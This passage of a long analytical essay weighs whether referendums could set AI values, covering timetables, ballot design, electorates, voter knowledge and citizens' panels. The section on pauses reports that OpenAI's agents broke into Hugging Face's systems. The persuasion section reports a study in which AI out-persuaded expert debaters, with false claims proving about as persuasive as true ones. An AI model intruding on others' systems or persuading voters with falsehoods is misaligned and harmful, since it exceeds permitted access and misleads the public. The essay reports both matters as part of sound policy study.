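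The Council of Europe's Venice Commission has since set out a stricter timetable in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022), with an absolute minimum of four weeks between calling a referendum and polling day. The code recommends a considerably longer period, especially for a subject the public has not yet discussed widely, and advises that the whole process last at least several months. Collecting signatures for a citizens' initiative takes additional time.

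The code also recommends that changes to the basic rules, such as who may vote and what effect the result has, not apply to a referendum held within a year of the change. This would delay a vote on AI values even more. The code is not binding, and Britain, which passes a new law for each referendum, does not follow it closely. But a country with no national referendums, such as the United States, would need well over a year to meet this standard.

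Citizens' initiatives are slower still. California's chatbot initiative would have taken about 13 months from filing to polling day. In Switzerland, sponsors have 18 months to collect signatures, parliament then has up to 30 months to consider the proposal, and the government has ten more months to hold the vote. The whole process can take almost five years, or almost six if parliament is working on a counter-proposal. The delay gives parliament time to negotiate a compromise. A process this slow would suit a lasting principle about AI better than a rule for a particular generation of models.

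### Acting first and voting later

If Swiss citizens collect enough signatures against a new law, it normally stays on hold until people have voted. Egger and Magni-Berton call this a suspensive referendum. The Swiss constitution also has a procedure for laws that cannot wait:

1. Parliament declares the law urgent, which takes a majority of all members in each chamber, and sets a date for it to expire.
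2. The law takes effect immediately.
3. Citizens can still collect signatures against it.
4. If they succeed, the law lapses one year after parliament passed it, unless voters have approved it by then.

Parliament may not renew an urgent law that voters have rejected. If the law has no basis in the constitution and is to last more than a year, it must go to a referendum even if no one has collected signatures, and a majority of both voters and cantons must approve it.

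Switzerland used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic. Parliament passed an emergency law on 25 September 2020, and most of it took effect the following day. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in June 2021, almost nine months later, 60% of voters approved the law. Voters also approved amendments in November 2021 and June 2023, each time with about 62% in favour.

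A legislature could treat AI values the same way. It could adopt a set of principles that developers must follow at once, and require a referendum on them within a year. The ballot paper would need to state which principles would apply if voters rejected these.

The procedure works only if people can undo what happens in the meantime. A developer can retrain a chatbot or take it offline, but cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) after thousands of people have copied it. Acting first would not help with the single, permanent system that some of the LessWrong commenters had in mind.

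A later vote may also favour whatever is already in place. By June 2021 many Swiss businesses depended on payments under the Covid-19 law, so their owners had a reason to vote to keep it. Companies and users might similarly depend on an AI system after a year, and would have to weigh their opinion of its principles against the disruption of changing it.

### What changes in 22 weeks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

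The lead changed 17 times in roughly 120 weeks, so the average gap between changes was also about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about three times (22 ÷ 7) in a referendum that took 22 weeks from the decision to hold it to polling day.

| Timetable | Length | Changes of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2015 | 8 days | Probably none |
| Council of Europe's absolute minimum | 4 weeks | None or one |
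| British minimum | 22 weeks | 3 |
| British minimum with three months of negotiation | About 8 months | 5 |
| Britain's vote on the European Union | 13 months | 8 |
| Swiss initiative at full length | 58 months | 36 |

The last figure assumes that the pace stays the same for almost five years, which nobody can know.

The number of changes overstates how quickly a ballot would go out of date. Epoch AI counts every new top score as a change, even when the difference is smaller than the margin of error. A new leader can also come from the same developer, as in 2025, when the lead passed from OpenAI's o3-pro to its GPT-5 and then to its GPT-5 Pro. Some short leads therefore ended because a company had improved on its own model, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents the short leads as a sign of fiercer competition.

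The rise in ability may be a better guide. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is about six points in 22 weeks, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A principle such as "do not deceive the user" would apply equally to both models, but a rule written for a chatbot that only answers questions might not cover a later model that can also spend the user's money.

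Developers revise their specifications at different speeds. OpenAI published its first model spec in May 2024 and had released five revised versions by the end of 2025. The first revision took nine months, but each of the last two came within about eight weeks of the previous version. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. A 22-week referendum would have fitted between Anthropic's two versions, but OpenAI might have revised its text twice during the campaign. Voters could avoid voting on every revision by deciding a few general principles and leaving the developer to update the rest.

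Open-weight models, which others can copy, are harder to govern by referendum. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. By the end of a 22-week vote, people could probably download a model as capable as the best one available when the vote began, and retrain it to follow other values. A referendum that covered only the leading company's products would not apply to such models.

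### Where the time pressure comes from

A president facing incoming missiles has a deadline that no agreement can extend, because the missiles are already on their way. AI developers face competitive pressure from what rivals might do while they wait. If every developer stopped at the same moment, voters could take as long as they needed to decide the next system's values.

Waiting would still have drawbacks. Existing systems would keep following principles that nobody had voted on, and people would have to wait for any benefits of a better system. But these drawbacks would build up gradually, without a fixed deadline.

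This difference supports the LessWrong commenter who rejected the nuclear comparison and thought that an AI race moving as fast as a nuclear launch would already be lost. There would be no time for a referendum, but holding one would probably not have saved anybody, because developers in such a hurry could not check whether their system followed the values they had chosen.

This argument deals with a race measured in minutes, but AI developers compete over weeks and months. They can have enough time to write a specification and test a model against it, yet not enough to wait for a referendum. If one company stopped for 22 weeks on its own, rivals could overtake it more than once, and it might lose its customers to systems whose values nobody had voted on. For that company the race is a real deadline, even though people created it. The commenter is right that AI values do not face the obstacle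 that rules out voting on a launch order, but that does not mean developers would wait for the result.

How much ground developers lose by pausing depends on who else pauses. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If all American developers paused together for a five-month referendum, they would still be ahead at the end of it if the gap were average, but not if it were only four months. A joint pause would therefore be a gamble for the United States, but a much better one than a pause by a single company.

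A country could also do much of the work before any deadline is set, by passing a general referendum law now, deciding who may vote, and testing possible questions about AI. It would then need only the ten-week campaign when it wanted a vote. Preparing this early would also let it meet the Council of Europe's one-year rule. But the questions would be about systems that did not exist yet, so drafters would have to keep to broad principles or revise their drafts regularly.

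### How much time a pause would give

In 2026 several AI companies slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI announced in August that it had imposed a two-week pause on the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Two weeks is less than a tenth of the shortest British referendum timetable. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident it had better safeguards.

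These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop despite the competition, but they would be difficult to use for a referendum. OpenAI stopped because of specific safety failures, and it alone could decide when to resume. An organiser needs a polling day fixed months ahead, and a pause that lasts until the company is satisfied might end before the campaign begins. People can also keep using the models already on sale while training is paused.

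Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for much more time in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on developers to coordinate how fast they move, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two". One year would be enough for the eight-month timetable. Two years would be enough for a country to pass new referendum rules, wait the recommended year before using them, and then hold a 22-week vote, but not for a full-length Swiss initiative.

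Amodei wanted the slowdown to give researchers time to make AI safer, not to hold referendums, and the researchers could use all of it. But electoral officials could test a question and run a campaign while engineers worked on safeguards, since the two jobs need different people. The engineers would still need to know which values voters had chosen before they finished training the AI, so a government that wanted a vote would need to start planning it when the slowdown began.

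## Writing the question and choosing the electorate for AI values

Even with enough time for a referendum, the organiser must decide what the ballot asks and who can vote. Seth Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that the public cannot settle these matters by voting, because the answers determine what "the values of society" turn out to be. (He is not the Baum who wrote with Steingrüber.) The organiser has to choose whose values count, how to record them and how to combine them. Each choice favours some results over others, even if the organiser is trying to be neutral.

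### Three possible ballots

A country could vote on whether anyone may build a very powerful AI system, on a few broad principles for it to follow, or on the full text of its specification.

| Ballot | Possible question | What the answer settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Should the ban on superintelligence end? | Whether development may go ahead | How the system should behave |
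| Principles | May an AI system mislead people for their own good? | Which of two values comes first | What counts as misleading in a particular case |
| Full text | Should this specification replace the current one? | Which of two documents applies | Which clauses people wanted |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed something close to a vote on whether to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. On 22 October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports on the statement's unusually varied supporters. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says the ban should be lifted only if scientists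 broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in".

The statement sets no figure for "strong" public support and does not mention a referendum, though a referendum would be the most formal way to measure it. Switzerland's electronic identity law passed with 50.4%, which few people would call strong support, so the organiser would need to set a higher threshold beforehand. Voters could meet only the condition of public support, because they cannot create a scientific consensus by voting. The law would also need a clear test for which systems it covers. Many of the American data-centre measures used a limit of 25 megawatts, which is much easier to check than whether a system outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

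The wording would matter a great deal. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, a condition that seems hard to oppose. Only 5% supported the status quo, which the release describes as unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including any who were undecided or would accept rapid development under some regulation.

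In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) also treat permission to build as the first collective decision about an AI system. Later decisions cover the training data, its labels, the type of model and the training objectives. Bachmann and colleagues think a model's technical details are usually too specialised for the public to decide directly, but people may still have views on their consequences, such as how much energy the system uses. A vote on a specification would leave many of these decisions to the developer.

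A ballot on principles works best when it asks about a conflict between them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a system that aims for the best outcome and learns that patients are more likely to continue a treatment when the system exaggerates its benefits. They would forbid the exaggeration but let the system choose what to emphasize, as an honest doctor does. Voters could approve or reject that rule. Somebody has to propose the principles first, and a developer could ask a sample of the public for them, as Anthropic did in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment.

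A vote on a full specification gives the least information for the amount of text. A rejection would not show which part to change, as with Switzerland's first electronic identity law. The ballot paper would also have to state whether a no vote would mean keeping the old specification, withdrawing the system or letting the developer write whatever it likes.

If voters decide separately whether to build an AI system and what principles it should follow, the order of the votes could change the result. Suppose 35% would support building it whatever its principles, 25% would oppose it regardless, and 40% would support it only under strict principles. Building wins with 75% if voters have already adopted strict principles, but loses with 35% if they have adopted lax ones. If the vote on building comes first, the 40% have to guess which principles will follow.

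### Sweden's three options

Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power shows how the choice of options can shape a result. Parliament called the consultative vote after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in March 1979. It also decided the wording of the ballot papers, which gave voters a choice of three "lines".

| Option | Main terms | Main supporters | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
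| Line 1 | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase out nuclear power | Moderates (conservatives) | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with public ownership of nuclear plants and a tax on excess hydroelectric profits | Social Democrats | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Build no more, and close the six working reactors within ten years | Centre Party and others | 38.7% |

The remaining voters mostly cast blank ballots. The fronts of the ballot papers for Lines 1 and 2 were almost identical, and the differences were on the back of the paper for Line 2. The Moderates would not support Line 2, mainly because of its terms on ownership and profits, so a disagreement about economic policy added an option to a vote on nuclear power. None of the lines let people vote to keep nuclear power permanently.

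Observers drew opposite conclusions from the result. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memo written twelve days later, described a wide margin in favour of expanding from six reactors to as many as 12. It put support at 53%, although Lines 1 and 2 together received 58%. Johan Bergenäs, a researcher on nuclear non-proliferation, describes the vote as a rejection of nuclear power. Both readings are defensible because the majority had voted to add reactors for the time being and end nuclear power later.

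Folkkampanjen's *The Referendum*, an account by Swedish anti-nuclear campaigners, calls the three-way choice political manipulation. The campaigners had reason to be suspicious of two such similar options, but splitting the slower phase-out in two could easily have helped Line 3, the faster one. If about 22,500 people, fewer than one voter in 200, had switched from Line 2 to Line 1, Line 3 would have come first, even though 58% would still have voted for a slower phase-out. However, separate lines let conservatives and Social Democrats campaign without endorsing each other's economic policies, and a joint option might have lost some of their supporters.

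Parliament then adopted a target of closing all the reactors by 2010. In 2010 it voted to allow new ones instead, according to *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017).

A vote on AI could have the same problem. Voters might be offered a developer's current specification, the same text with stronger protection for children, and a much stricter document. People who broadly like the current text would split between the first two, and the strict document could come first with well under half the vote.

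Democratic Audit's *Referendums can be more effective if voters can choose from several options* (2019) notes that a vote between two options always produces a majority, while a vote between three may not. *Lessons from International Multi-Option Referendum Experiences* covers more than 100 referendums with several options, so Sweden's was far from unique. *Voting beyond vetoing* recommends letting people approve several options or rank them, which makes a clear majority much more likely. With ranked ballots in Sweden, officials could have eliminated Line 1 and transferred each of its votes to that voter's second choice. Line 2 would then have won a majority if 49% of Line 1's supporters had ranked it second.

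### Clause by clause or all at once

Even with only two options, the organiser can change the outcome by joining clauses together or separating them. Suppose five people vote on three clauses for an AI specification:

- **Clause A:** the system never lies to a user.
- **Clause B:** it alerts the police to credible threats of violence.
- **Clause C:** it refuses to write political advertisements.

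| Voter | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Clauses the voter supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | Passes 3–2 | |

Every clause passes, but voters 1, 2 and 3 are each outvoted on two of the three. This is called Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If the same clauses go to a single vote instead, and people support the package only when they agree with most of it, voters 1, 2 and 3 vote no and the package fails 3–2.

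The preferences follow the same pattern as in the election between Reed and Shaw, but here the organiser determines the result by choosing the voting method. Neither method is obviously fairer. Separate votes show whether each clause has a majority, while a single vote shows whether people would accept all the clauses together. An organiser could use both by holding votes on the clauses and then on the assembled text. In this example, the assembled text would fail and the old specification would stay in force.

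The example assumes that each voter gives every clause equal weight. If voter 1 cared far more about lying than about the other two subjects, that voter might support the package because of clause A, and the package would then pass.

Voting on each clause separately can also produce a contradictory text. Voters might approve one clause telling the system to obey local law and another forbidding it to mislead people by leaving things out. Kazeev and Phan give an example where these conflict. Europe's "right to be forgotten" can require companies to withhold certain information about a person, which makes an answer deliberately incomplete. Voters would also have to decide which clause takes priority.

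### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Ranking principles by majority vote can fail even when every voter has a clear ranking. Suppose three people rank honesty, safety and privacy.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Honesty | Safety | Privacy |
| Ben | Safety | Privacy | Honesty |
| Chloe | Privacy | Honesty | Safety |

Two of the three put honesty above safety, two put safety above privacy, and two put privacy above honesty. Whichever principle the specification places first, a majority would prefer a different one.

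The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, and set three conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
2. The group's order between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
3. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

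With three or more options, no rule can satisfy all three.

The theorem does not show that votes on AI values are meaningless. It does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule works well. With more options, it shows only that some sets of preferences could cause a problem, and in many real votes one option beats every other. It also does not cover methods that ask people to score each option instead of ranking it, though these have other weaknesses. The theorem is not a reason to prefer experts to the public, since a committee of philosophers ranking the same three principles could produce the same circle as Ana, Ben and Chloe.

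A related result by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite concerns tactical voting, which means voting for something other than one's first choice to get a better outcome. Baum notes that under common conditions no voting method removes the incentive to do this. For example, a Swede who preferred Line 1 but feared Line 3 had good reason to vote for Line 2. Vote counts are therefore an imperfect record of what people wanted.

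### Whose vote counts

The organiser also has to choose an electorate. The three most obvious options differ in whom they exclude and in which developers their votes could affect.

| Electorate | Who has no vote | Who could run it | Which developers it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | People abroad who use the system or feel its effects | The state's electoral authority | Those based there or selling there |
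| A developer's users | People the system affects who do not use it | The developer | That developer only |
| Everyone on Earth | In practice, people whose governments would not allow a free vote | No existing body | All of them, if governments cooperated |

All three would normally exclude children and people not yet born. They would also exclude animals, whose interests prompted Worley's post.

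A national vote is by far the easiest to organise, and a country can widen its electorate somewhat. Sweden let everyone who could vote in local elections take part in its 1980 referendum, according to Researchdata.se's *Referendum study 1980*. This included foreign citizens, whom Researchdata.se's *Swedish electoral data* counts separately. Switzerland has experience with referendums and could hold one on AI values under its existing rules, but none of the leading developers has its headquarters there. Most are based in the United States and China, which hold no national referendums. Even if the United States held one, its voters would be drawn from only about 4% of the world's population.

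A company could hold a vote of its users across borders, and it would have direct control over the system. But the vote would exclude many of the people who object most to the product. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, cites surveys in which about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day. People tend to say that AI helps with most of the things they use it for, but Americans also think it is more likely to make society worse than better. Users and the wider public might therefore vote quite differently. The company would also have to stop people voting from several accounts, and it could restrict the vote to customers likely to agree with it. Giving a say only to allies is one of the simplest methods on Baum's list of ways to manipulate collective decisions.

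A world vote would fit an AI system that affects everyone, but nobody has the authority or the voter registers to run one. Campaigners sometimes speak as if a smaller survey were enough. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable and that the institute had, although its poll covered only the United States.

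### Equal weight for every person

In the comments on *Moral Alignment*, supporters of equal weight saw one vote for each living human as a practical bargain between rival governments and companies, whether or not it was also the fairest choice. The rule is easy to state and hard to adjust in anyone's favour. One commenter added that the rivals could agree to inspect the AI's instructions, and that simple instructions are easier to check. On this view, animals have no vote because nobody needs to bargain with them, though people who care about animals could use their own votes to protect them.

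A sceptic replied that they knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight, and that even most democracies do not give their own citizens equal weight. Switzerland supports the second point. Initiatives there need a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters, which gives a voter in a small canton more influence than one in a large canton.

Giving each country one vote, as the United Nations General Assembly does, is just as simple as giving each person equal weight. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the American government would have reason to prefer one vote per country, while India would have reason to prefer one vote per person. Even simple rules can have obvious winners and losers, and negotiators will look for the simple rule that suits them.

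The argument for giving everyone equal weight is strongest when nobody knows which company is ahead. A company that expects to build the system first gains little by accepting a share proportional to its staff, but one that thinks it may well lose could see equal shares as insurance against getting nothing.

Bachmann and colleagues think the people with the most at stake may deserve more weight in some decisions, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set those weights democratically. That would take the choice away from the developer, but somebody would still have to decide who sits on the council.

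### Should a majority decide at all?

The main case for voting is that it could make principles legitimate when nobody can prove them correct. Steingrüber and Baum also consider the simpler claim that people know what is good for them, so they would be unlikely to harm themselves, while biased experts might harm them. Supporters would have to show that the experts are biased and that voters would do better. They would also have to account for votes such as Brexit, in which people arguably acted against their own interests. Critics who cite Brexit, however, need some way of knowing people's interests other than asking them.

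Masley accepts democratic control over government but objects to letting majorities set the values of chatbots. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. If the Muslim residents want to build a mosque, they will probably lose the vote. That vote would be democratic in one sense, but it would force the majority's religion on a minority. Swiss voters did something similar in 2009, when 57.5% approved a constitutional ban on building minarets.

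Masley also thinks majorities are sometimes wrong. He writes that an AI that followed the median American would be unsure about evolution. He also points to a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slave-owning Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, though he admits that some respondents may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson. He is glad that the leading chatbots disagree with these views.

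Evolution is a question of fact, however, so it doesn't need to be on a ballot about values. The objection is more serious when the majority disagrees with Masley about morality. He says that today's models reflect many values that he and other educated city-dwellers hold but most people, in America or the world, do not. A religious conservative could ask why those values should prevail instead of the majority's. Masley would have to answer that chatbots are private products, and that people can choose between them or not use them at all. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot but much weaker for a single system that shapes everybody's future.

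His argument still allows a referendum on whether to build advanced AI. He thinks citizens should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and that they may also demand limits on AI that creates comparable dangers.

Developers may be reluctant to share influence with people whose views they dislike. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes an ethics board that Google set up with nine outside members and no legal power to block anything. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Within a week of the announcement, other members had resigned and the board had collapsed. A developer that could not keep one conservative on an advisory board would probably find it much harder to accept a national electorate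 in which millions of people agree with her.

Kazeev and Phan distrust public preferences for a different reason. When people rate a model's answers for training, they tend to reward those that agree with them, even when the answers are wrong. Kazeev and Phan also report that the same people say they value honesty and accuracy when asked directly. This is a good argument against relying on ratings, but it partly supports a referendum, because a ballot would ask people what they want from AI in general instead of having them rate answers that may agree with them. Voters might still not know enough to choose well.

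### Fixed rights and voted matters

Many democracies deal with this conflict by protecting some rights from ordinary majorities and letting people vote on the rest. Kazeev and Phan propose a similar arrangement for AI. Every system would have to be accurate, honest and lawful, whatever people preferred. Within those limits, developers could adapt systems to different cultures and to reasonable disagreements about values.

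The floor also needs defending. Kazeev and Phan accept that some governments pass unjust laws, and that some require AI systems to endorse particular claims, so "lawful" and "honest" may conflict. In that case, they say, a developer must either obey or leave the country. They also take seriously the objection that their floor reflects one culture. Their list has no explicit protection for religious or ethnic minorities, which Masley's town would need. An organiser could instead start from the rights in existing constitutions and human rights treaties, which have more public authority than a list written by a developer or two researchers.

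*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests first setting strict limits on matters such as safety and privacy. Where people still disagree, the system might present several positions, adapt to the user's situation, or follow a decision that the public has helped to make. This reduces the number of questions that need a vote. A Catholic and a Muslim can each ask a chatbot for advice within their own faith, so no vote is needed on which religion it should follow. But a rule on when it must report a threat to the police has to be the same for everyone, because the person under threat cannot choose the chatbot's settings.

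| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | No help with weapons of mass destruction; no worse service because of someone's religion |
| Put to a vote | When to report a threat of violence; whether to write political advertisements |
| Left to the user | Tone, language, religious or cultural perspective |

Fixed rights protect minorities only if they are harder to change than the other rules. Switzerland's constitution guaranteed freedom of religion before the 2009 vote, but the initiative amended the constitution itself, so the guarantee did not stop it. A law on AI could require a two-thirds majority to alter the fixed rights, or keep them off the ballot. A court or another body independent of the developer would also have to decide which proposals affect those rights before the ballots are printed.

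## Whether voters can judge a technical question

Even after an organiser has decided what to ask and who can vote, voters must be able to tell which answer they prefer. Robert Dahl and the Swiss government both thought nuclear policy was too technical for the public, and people now raise the same objection to a vote on AI.

### Why a voter might not study the question

The objection does not assume that voters are stupid. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so a voter who spends a weekend studying the question gives up the weekend and changes nothing. Economists call the choice not to bother "rational ignorance". Let *p* be the chance that one vote decides the result, *B* what the better result is worth to the voter, and *c* the cost of finding out which result is better. Studying pays only if

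*pB* > *c*

Suppose the better result is worth $100,000 to a voter, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. Studying the question is then worth at most one cent to that voter. A technical question takes more effort to study, and the voter may still get the answer wrong.

The expected benefit of an informed vote is larger for voters who care about other people. If the better result is worth $100 to each of 50 million citizens, the total is $5 billion, and a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $500. That would justify a few evenings of reading. Legislators still have more reason to study a bill, because one vote among a few hundred is much more likely to be decisive. They also have paid staff to help.

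### Questions of fact and questions of value

How much voters need to study depends on the question on the ballot. Specialists can usually answer questions of fact, such as whether a safeguard will work, better than the public can, but they have no special authority on questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable. Launch policy and AI specifications both involve questions of fact and value.

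| Subject | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting out a nuclear attack | Would enough submarines survive to strike back? | How much deterrence is it worth losing to avoid a launch on a false alarm? |
| A second official's consent to a launch | How long would it take to get? | Should one person be able to start a nuclear war? |
| An AI system refusing dangerous requests | How often does the safeguard stop someone who means harm? | How many honest users may it turn away for each dangerous one? |
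| An AI system reporting threats of violence | How well can it tell a threat from a joke? | When does a threat matter more than the user's privacy? |

Suppose a safeguard turns away 200 honest users for each dangerous one it stops. Engineers can measure that number but cannot tell the public whether it is too high. If voters set a limit of 100, the developer has to improve the safeguard, and no new vote is needed if the figure later falls to 50. A ballot that sets a limit and leaves the measuring to an independent body would therefore stay relevant longer than one about a particular safeguard.

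Values and facts are harder to separate when the facts are in dispute. A Swiss voter in 1962 who believed the promise of "clean" bombs could vote against the nuclear ban while sharing most of its supporters' values. AI researchers disagree about how likely a very powerful system is to cause a disaster, so a voter can be sure how much risk is acceptable and still not know which researchers to believe.

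### Borrowing other people's knowledge

Most people handle technical questions as they handle medicine, by relying on someone who knows more. According to a Newswise summary of their work (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that a reasoned choice does not require full information, only "the ability to predict the consequences of actions". An endorsement can be enough to give voters that ability.

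The best-known evidence comes from California, where voters faced five competing initiatives on insurance reform in November 1988. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer campaigners all had their own measures, and the campaigns cost more than $80 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed more than 300 Los Angeles County voters as they left the polls. He asked them about the details of the measures and which ones the insurance industry supported. People who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like people who knew the details, while those who knew neither voted differently.

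Later researchers found limits to this result. One re-analysis of Lupia's data showed that his scale gave higher knowledge scores to people who left questions unanswered. People can also vote as a well-informed person would without voting for what they want. In a study of Proposition 7, a 2008 Californian measure on renewable energy, voters who knew the facts the researchers asked about were no better than other voters at matching their votes to their preferences. Other research found that voters use shortcuts much less often than scholars assume, although most still have reasons for their choice. It also found that voters learn more about a measure when there is an active campaign.

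The Swiss have the most practice with referendums. The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi analysed surveys that followed national votes between 1981 and 1999, and concluded that most people who took part had considered the arguments, while the least informed tended not to vote. His findings are encouraging about the quality of the votes, but less so about how well they represent the public. The 1963 vote on nuclear arms suggests that even experienced voters can be confused about what they are voting on.

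Endorsements help voters most when a group's interest is obvious and its opponents are on the other side. Drivers, for example, could guess why insurers liked a measure. Voters would have learned less from the endorsements of California's chatbot initiative, because OpenAI and Common Sense Media ended up supporting the same text. Supporters of the call to ban superintelligence are so varied that their names give a loyal party voter little guidance.

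### Letting a small group study for everyone

A citizens' panel is a group drawn by lot to resemble the population, which hears evidence and deliberates before it recommends or decides. Its members have time to study the question, which most voters lack. They also have more reason to study it, because each has a large say in the outcome, so rational ignorance is much less of a problem.

Oregon began using panels to inform voters about state initiatives in 2010. They worked as follows:

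1. Organisers drew about two dozen registered voters by lot, balancing the group by characteristics such as age, party and region.
2. Over four or five days, the members questioned campaigners from both sides and independent experts.
3. They agreed on a short statement of the most important facts and added arguments for and against the measure.
4. The state printed the statement in the official pamphlet that it sends to voters.

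One panel in 2010 considered a measure to lengthen minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. Its members opposed the measure by 21 to 3, but 57% of voters approved it. In an online experiment before the election, roughly two-thirds of people who had not read the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who had. The statement therefore seems to have persuaded its readers, but too few people read it, and fewer than half of Oregon's voters had heard of the panel.

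An Oregon panel also studied a technology in 2014 and split 11 to 9 against compulsory labels on genetically modified food. The measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The panel's statement could have decided a result that close, but so could many other factors.

South Korea's government asked a panel for a recommendation on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, instead of holding a referendum. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel them, but builders had finished more than a quarter of the work when he took office in 2017. His government suspended construction and appointed a neutral committee, which surveyed about 20,000 people and drew 500 of them for the panel. Members received written materials and online lectures over about a month, then met for three days in October to hear both sides and discuss the question in small groups. Of the 500, 471 completed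 the process.

| When the panel answered | Finish the reactors | Cancel them | Undecided | Share for finishing, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57% |
| Before the final discussions | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59% |
| At the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59% |

When the committee asked them to choose one or the other, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors. The government did so, although the president had campaigned against them.

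The last column hardly changes, so this was not the large swing towards nuclear power that observers often describe. Deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds, and they divided in about the same proportion as those who already had a view. Some people may have switched in both directions. The panel also judged the two reactors separately from the country's general direction, since 53.2% of its members wanted to rely less on nuclear power in future. A yes-or-no vote on the reactors would not have shown that preference.

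A panel on AI values could write a statement before a national vote, as in Oregon, or recommend which options should go on the ballot. Organizers would need to choose expert witnesses more carefully than in either of these cases, because many of the people who know most about how AI systems behave work for developers, and much of the evidence about a particular system comes from the company that built it.

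### How persuasive AI is

Voters also have to learn during a campaign, while others try to influence them. AI may make those efforts more effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched 6,923 people with either an AI system or a human persuader for almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

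| Persuader | Average gain in agreement over the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight hours preparing. The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

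Voters are short of information, so giving them more is not necessarily bad. But false claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Whether they ended up better informed depended on how accurate the AI was.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not show that AI could swing an electorate. They paid volunteers to talk to an AI with no opponent arguing back, and they measured opinions instead of votes. Among people they contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign had such conversations with 5% of voters, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.6 points at first and still be about 0.1 points higher months later. Austria's nuclear vote was close enough for an effect of that size to matter, but most referendums are not. However, a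 campaign could hold these conversations in the final week, leaving little time for the effect to fade.

### Personal messages and the 2026 midterms

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to damage citizens' initiatives in particular. A single person could use AI to draft a legally sound proposal and find the people most likely to sign it. During the campaign, each voter might see a different message designed around their own fears, so citizens would no longer be arguing about the same things. Altman also warns that simple AI summaries of a complicated law can make people feel they understand it when they do not.

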